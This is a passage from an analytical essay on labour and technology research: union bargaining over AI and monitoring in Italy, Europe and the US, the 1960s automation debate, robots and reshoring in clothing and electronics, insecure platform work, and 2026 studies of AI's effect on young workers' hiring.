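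Agreements also do not show what happens in practice. A company may use the data for discipline despite a clause that bans it, or may have no such clause and never look at the data. An agreement may not mention monitoring because the firm has little technology, because the inspectorate gave permission instead, or because the employer treated the device as a work tool. To find out how much monitoring workers face, researchers would have to visit workplaces, interview staff or inspect the systems.

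### Later agreements on AI

Later surveys suggest that bargaining over AI has spread, but most unions still don't have an agreement on it. In 2023 Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues surveyed officials from unions in UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, for *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*. Of the 90 who answered whether their union had an agreement that covered AI, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% didn't know. Unions with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

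In the United States, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,634 union members. About 38% said that their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and the rest reported none or didn't know. The share was 54.5% in the service workers' union SEIU and 17.4% in the public employees' union AFSCME. These are members' impressions, and many people have never read their contract. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed the texts of over 500 agreements and collected technology provisions from more than 175. These figures aren't directly comparable with Armaroli and Dagnino's 6.6%, because each counts something different.

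Some agreements change what the software does. Brunnerová and colleagues describe a 2019 deal between the GMB union and the British delivery company Hermes. It required Hermes to alter its automated payment system so that couriers always received at least the minimum wage, and it gave couriers a way to contest automated decisions. Such terms are closer than a ban on marketing use to what De Stefano meant by negotiating an algorithm, but they are still unusual. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* notes that European agreements often lack a right to challenge automated decisions or to consult an outside data expert.

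Peruzzi's study gives the most detailed view of recent Italian bargaining. He selected company and local agreements from 2023 to 2025 that referred to technology or digitalisation, and found that just over a third named AI. The most common subject was training. The agreements were weaker on the points that matter most for algorithmic management. Their duties to inform workers were too general, and they contained too little on human oversight, discrimination and profiling. This may be partly because AI is still new to many firms. Peruzzi cites a December 2025 survey by the employers' association Confindustria in which only 11.5% of companies were using or testing it.

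Italian negotiators have begun to address the lack of training that worried De Stefano. According to Peruzzi, the 2025 national agreement for the electricity industry requires companies and unions to receive training before they meet to discuss AI. In *Assessment Comparative Report*, Armaroli, Gillis and colleagues (2023) compared bargaining over workplace data in twelve countries for a European project that trains union representatives, with Dagnino as an outside expert.

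In March 2025 the call-centre company Konecta Italia signed an agreement on AI with the communication workers' union SLC-CGIL. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* calls it Italy's first company-level AI agreement, although Brunnerová and colleagues had already counted the 2018 Partesa deal as bargaining over AI. The Konecta agreement defines AI as a tool, not a replacement for workers. It includes safeguards against surveillance when the company collects data to train AI and gives the union a role in governing the technology.

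Partnership on AI attributes the union's leverage to Italy's sector-level bargaining and to laws requiring companies to negotiate over new technology. This supports Armaroli and Dagnino's view that Italian law had given unions an opportunity, though few had used it by 2018. The union's representatives were less confident about the longer term, because they found it harder to protect members against job losses and later uses of the data.

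## History, industry studies and the question of job loss

The special issue emphasises working conditions, but it also devotes much of its space to job losses, which the Konecta negotiators found hard to guard against. Five of its eleven articles deal with employment and the wider economy.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) describes an earlier American panic about automation. Unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, with a ten-month recession in between. Many people blamed electronic machinery, and *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", but the fear turned out to be unfounded.

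The American law professor Miriam Cherry wrote about this period for the special issue. For a companion article, *Back to the future* (Cherry, 2020), she studied the ILO's archives, especially the information its Bureau of Automation collected. According to the abstract, the debates of the time mixed optimism with fear, and people at the ILO raised many of the policies that reformers propose today, but none of these ideas became regulation.

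In 1966 a US national commission on automation recommended an income floor for poor families, public jobs for people who could find no other work, and two years of free education after high school.

Such plans most likely lost support because the emergency passed. US unemployment fell below 4% in 1966, and The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) notes that the debate ended suddenly in the mid-1960s. This explains the outcome in the US better than the outcome at the ILO, where a new convention also needs a two-thirds vote of delegates from governments, employers and unions. That may be hard to get for a problem that seems to be going away.

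Archives are good evidence of who proposed an idea and when, but they can't show whether it would have worked, because a proposal that never became a rule left no results to study.

Finkin's article covers earlier American debates about workers displaced by machines. According to De Stefano's introduction, Finkin concludes that worsening conditions should concern us more than the number of jobs. Finkin also published a chapter, *Technology and jobs* (2020), in *Regulating the Platform Economy*.

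Past false alarms about job loss are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that the next forecast is false, and it matters why they failed. The American Interest points out that the mid-century forecasters expected too much of the computers of their time. ENIAC, an early computer that remained in service until 1955, weighed 30 tons and at first could store only 20 ten-digit numbers. That explanation gives little reason to dismiss forecasts about software that can now do many of the tasks in an office job.

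A good overall outcome can also hide harm to particular people. *Robotics and reshoring*, an ILO book by Bárcia de Mattos, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), gives the example of the power loom, which took over most of the work of weaving cloth in the nineteenth century. Weaving jobs increased overall, but many handloom weavers suffered.

Economists have found different effects of industrial robots in different places. In her introduction to the ILO book, Sukti Dasgupta reports that Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on total hours worked in 17 developed countries between 1993 and 2007, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States over a similar period and estimated that each additional robot displaced more than five workers.

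### Sewing robots and phone factories

David Kucera and Fernanda Bárcia de Mattos, who worked together at the ILO, studied clothing and electronics because both industries employ large numbers of people, many of them women, in developing countries that export to richer ones. Their case studies appear in the special issue and as two chapters in *Robotics and reshoring*. They thought most developing countries had less to fear from robots in their own factories than from robots in or near rich countries, which could let companies move production back there, a move economists call reshoring.

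Frey and Osborne's method gives sewing machine operators an 89% risk of automation and electronics assemblers a 95% risk. These estimates depend heavily on the method. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn accounted for the different tasks people do within the same occupation, they put 9% of US jobs at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

Bárcia de Mattos and Kucera, in slides also called *Robotics and Reshoring*, make a different objection, that a machine has to be cheaper than the workers as well as able to do their job. Routine work is most common in developing countries, so those countries would have the most robots if technical feasibility alone determined where robots are used. Instead, most robots are in rich countries and China.

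The ILO book gives these figures for the leading exporters in each industry:

| | Clothing and footwear | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employees in developing countries, 2000 to about 2015 | 6.5 million to 15.5 million | 4.2 million to 11.2 million |
| Formal employees in developed countries, 2000 to about 2015 | 2.8 million to 1.5 million | 3.7 million to 3.3 million |
| Industry's share of the world's industrial robots, 2016 | 0.1% (textiles and garments) | 13.3% |
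| Main technical obstacle | Lining up soft fabric | Fitting small, delicate parts into tight spaces |

Machines already did much of the cutting in clothing factories. Sewing is harder to automate because someone has to line up pieces of soft fabric precisely, and the fabrics, sizes and styles keep changing.

Kucera describes several ways around the difficulty of handling soft fabric by machine. The American company Sewbo stiffened fabric with a chemical that washes out in water, so that an ordinary robot arm could handle it like sheet metal. Sewbo made a complete T-shirt this way, but the method can't work on waterproof cloth. SoftWear Automation left the fabric soft and used sensors that count its threads to guide it through the machine. The Italian firm MAICA left the handling to workers, who feed the pieces of a shirt into computer-controlled machines that each do one step. Factories in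 Portugal and Sri Lanka were already using MAICA's machines, and Kucera thinks this mixture of human and machine work could last.

Kucera is more doubtful about some claims of full automation. The Chinese manufacturer Tianyuan Garments reportedly invested $20 million in an American factory with 21 SoftWear production lines. Tianyuan's chairman said the lines could make a T-shirt every 22 seconds and 800,000 a day. Kucera calculated that even if each line made one every 22 seconds around the clock, the factory would produce just over 80,000 a day. Other reports put output at 1.2 million or 23 million a year. With estimates this far apart, outsiders had no good way to check the claim that the shirts would cost as little as shirts from Bangladesh.

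Electronics factories had far more robots, but those making components outnumbered those assembling products by more than three to one. Short product cycles are also a problem for assembly robots, since a machine built for one phone may be useless for the next.

Even where the technology works, it may not be worth using. At Samsung's plant in Gumi, South Korea, 14 machines could join a phone's main parts and seal its case in 13 minutes. Yet by one estimate only about 8% of the company's phones came from South Korea. A 2015 study found that processing a phone in Viet Nam cost 30% of what it cost in South Korea. Foxconn, the largest contract manufacturer of electronics, announced in 2011 that it would install a million robots within three years, but it had only about 50,000 by 2015.

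Some production did return to rich countries. The Reshoring Initiative, an American group, counted 75 cases in US textiles and clothing from 2007 to 2015, which created 3,226 jobs. That is far fewer than the roughly 331,000 formal jobs that the US clothing and footwear industry lost between 2000 and 2015.

In a more ambitious case, Adidas opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States. Bárcia de Mattos and Kucera also mentioned plans for Britain and France in their slides. In November 2019 the company announced that it would close both factories and move the technology to Asia, where most of its suppliers were. Bárcia de Mattos and Kucera concluded that more production was still leaving rich countries than returning. But they did not dismiss the risk, because companies that produce near their customers can deliver faster and end up with less unsold stock.

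Robots can also affect workers before anyone installs them. Kucera cites a union leader in Bangladesh who said factory owners threatened to automate jobs if workers didn't agree to management's plans. The fear of job loss adds to the employer's power, which is De Stefano's main subject.

Case studies can reveal obstacles that a single risk score for an occupation misses. They are less useful for predicting how quickly engineers will overcome those obstacles, and a few well-known companies may not be typical. Much of the information also came from the business press and firms with a product to sell. In a follow-up, *Disruption in the apparel industry* (2021), Bárcia de Mattos, Eisenbraun and colleagues interviewed senior staff at leading clothing brands and still found little automation.

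Statistical studies of reshoring have produced mixed results. *Robots, shoring patterns and employment* reports that industries that adopted robots did not significantly change the domestic share of their inputs. But Faber, whom Dasgupta cites, found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico by reducing Mexican exports. Mexican workers could therefore lose their jobs because of American robots even if no company announced that it was moving a factory back to the United States.

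### Outsourcing and insecure work

Berg argues that technology is moving work into less secure forms rather than ending it. Companies use technology to shift tasks from employees to contract, temporary and casual workers, who then carry more of the financial risk. For example, an insurer that employs typists could split their work into single pages and pay people online for each one. The typing would still get done, but the people doing it would have no sick pay or predictable income.

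Berg sets out a hierarchy of labour that includes "heteromated labor". The term comes from Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, which uses it for technology that pushes critical tasks onto its users. At a self-service till, for example, customers do the scanning that a cashier used to be paid to do. Ekbia and Nardi argue that heteromation brings people displaced by automation back into work, on terms that upset the usual ways of rewarding them.

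In the abstract of her article, Berg calls on governments to protect all workers whatever their contract, reduce working time, and make sure that technology serves the world of work. The first proposal deals most directly with the problem she describes, because companies would save less by replacing employees with casual workers if both had the same rights. The third proposal is harder to assess, since people could agree with it and still disagree about almost any particular system.

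Labour-market research can show how insecure work has grown, but it cannot as easily isolate technology's part in that growth. Berg says that the trend is decades old and that globalisation accelerated it. Like De Stefano, she denies that the outcome is inevitable. Her account supports her case for reform, but it also means that a rise in temporary contracts does not by itself measure technology's effect.

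According to the editor's summary, the article by Uma Rani, an ILO economist, and Parminder Jeet Singh, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, concerns the flow of data and online piecework from developing to industrialised countries, and who gains from it. A worker in Kenya might, for instance, receive a single payment of a few cents for labelling the cars in a photograph, while a company abroad can use the label to train software that it sells for years.

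Research on platforms can locate the workers and their clients. To show that developing countries lose from the exchange, researchers would also need to know what the workers could earn locally and what the data are worth to the companies that collect them.

### Young workers in 2026

Berg complains in the abstract that debates on the future of work gave "far too much attention" to possible job losses. Later evidence on young workers tests this claim.

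Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) studied US jobs that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

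Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests that another cause, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the problem in other countries too. Such a cause would explain the difference between occupations in France only if it affected those exposed to AI more.

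Economists had seen a similar pattern before the special issue. Dauth and colleagues, whom Dasgupta also cites, found that between 1994 and 2014 robots led manufacturers in Germany to hire fewer new workers but did not push out existing ones.

The 2026 evidence partly weakens the claim that job loss drew too much attention. None of the three studies found the mass unemployment that the press had predicted, so the complaint about those predictions still holds. But if AI is preventing even a fairly small group of people from getting their first jobs, then job loss deserved more attention of a different kind. Most of the issue's proposals on algorithmic management protect people who already have jobs. Bargaining over monitoring does not help a graduate whom no firm hires, and an agreement that protects current staff from dismissal could even encourage an employer to save money by recruiting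 fewer people.

The French result might also support Berg, because it concerns permanent hiring. Employers may have given young people temporary contracts instead, which would be the insecurity she describes, or stopped recruiting them, which would be a loss of jobs that dismissal figures don't capture. Comparing temporary hiring in the same occupations would help show which happened.
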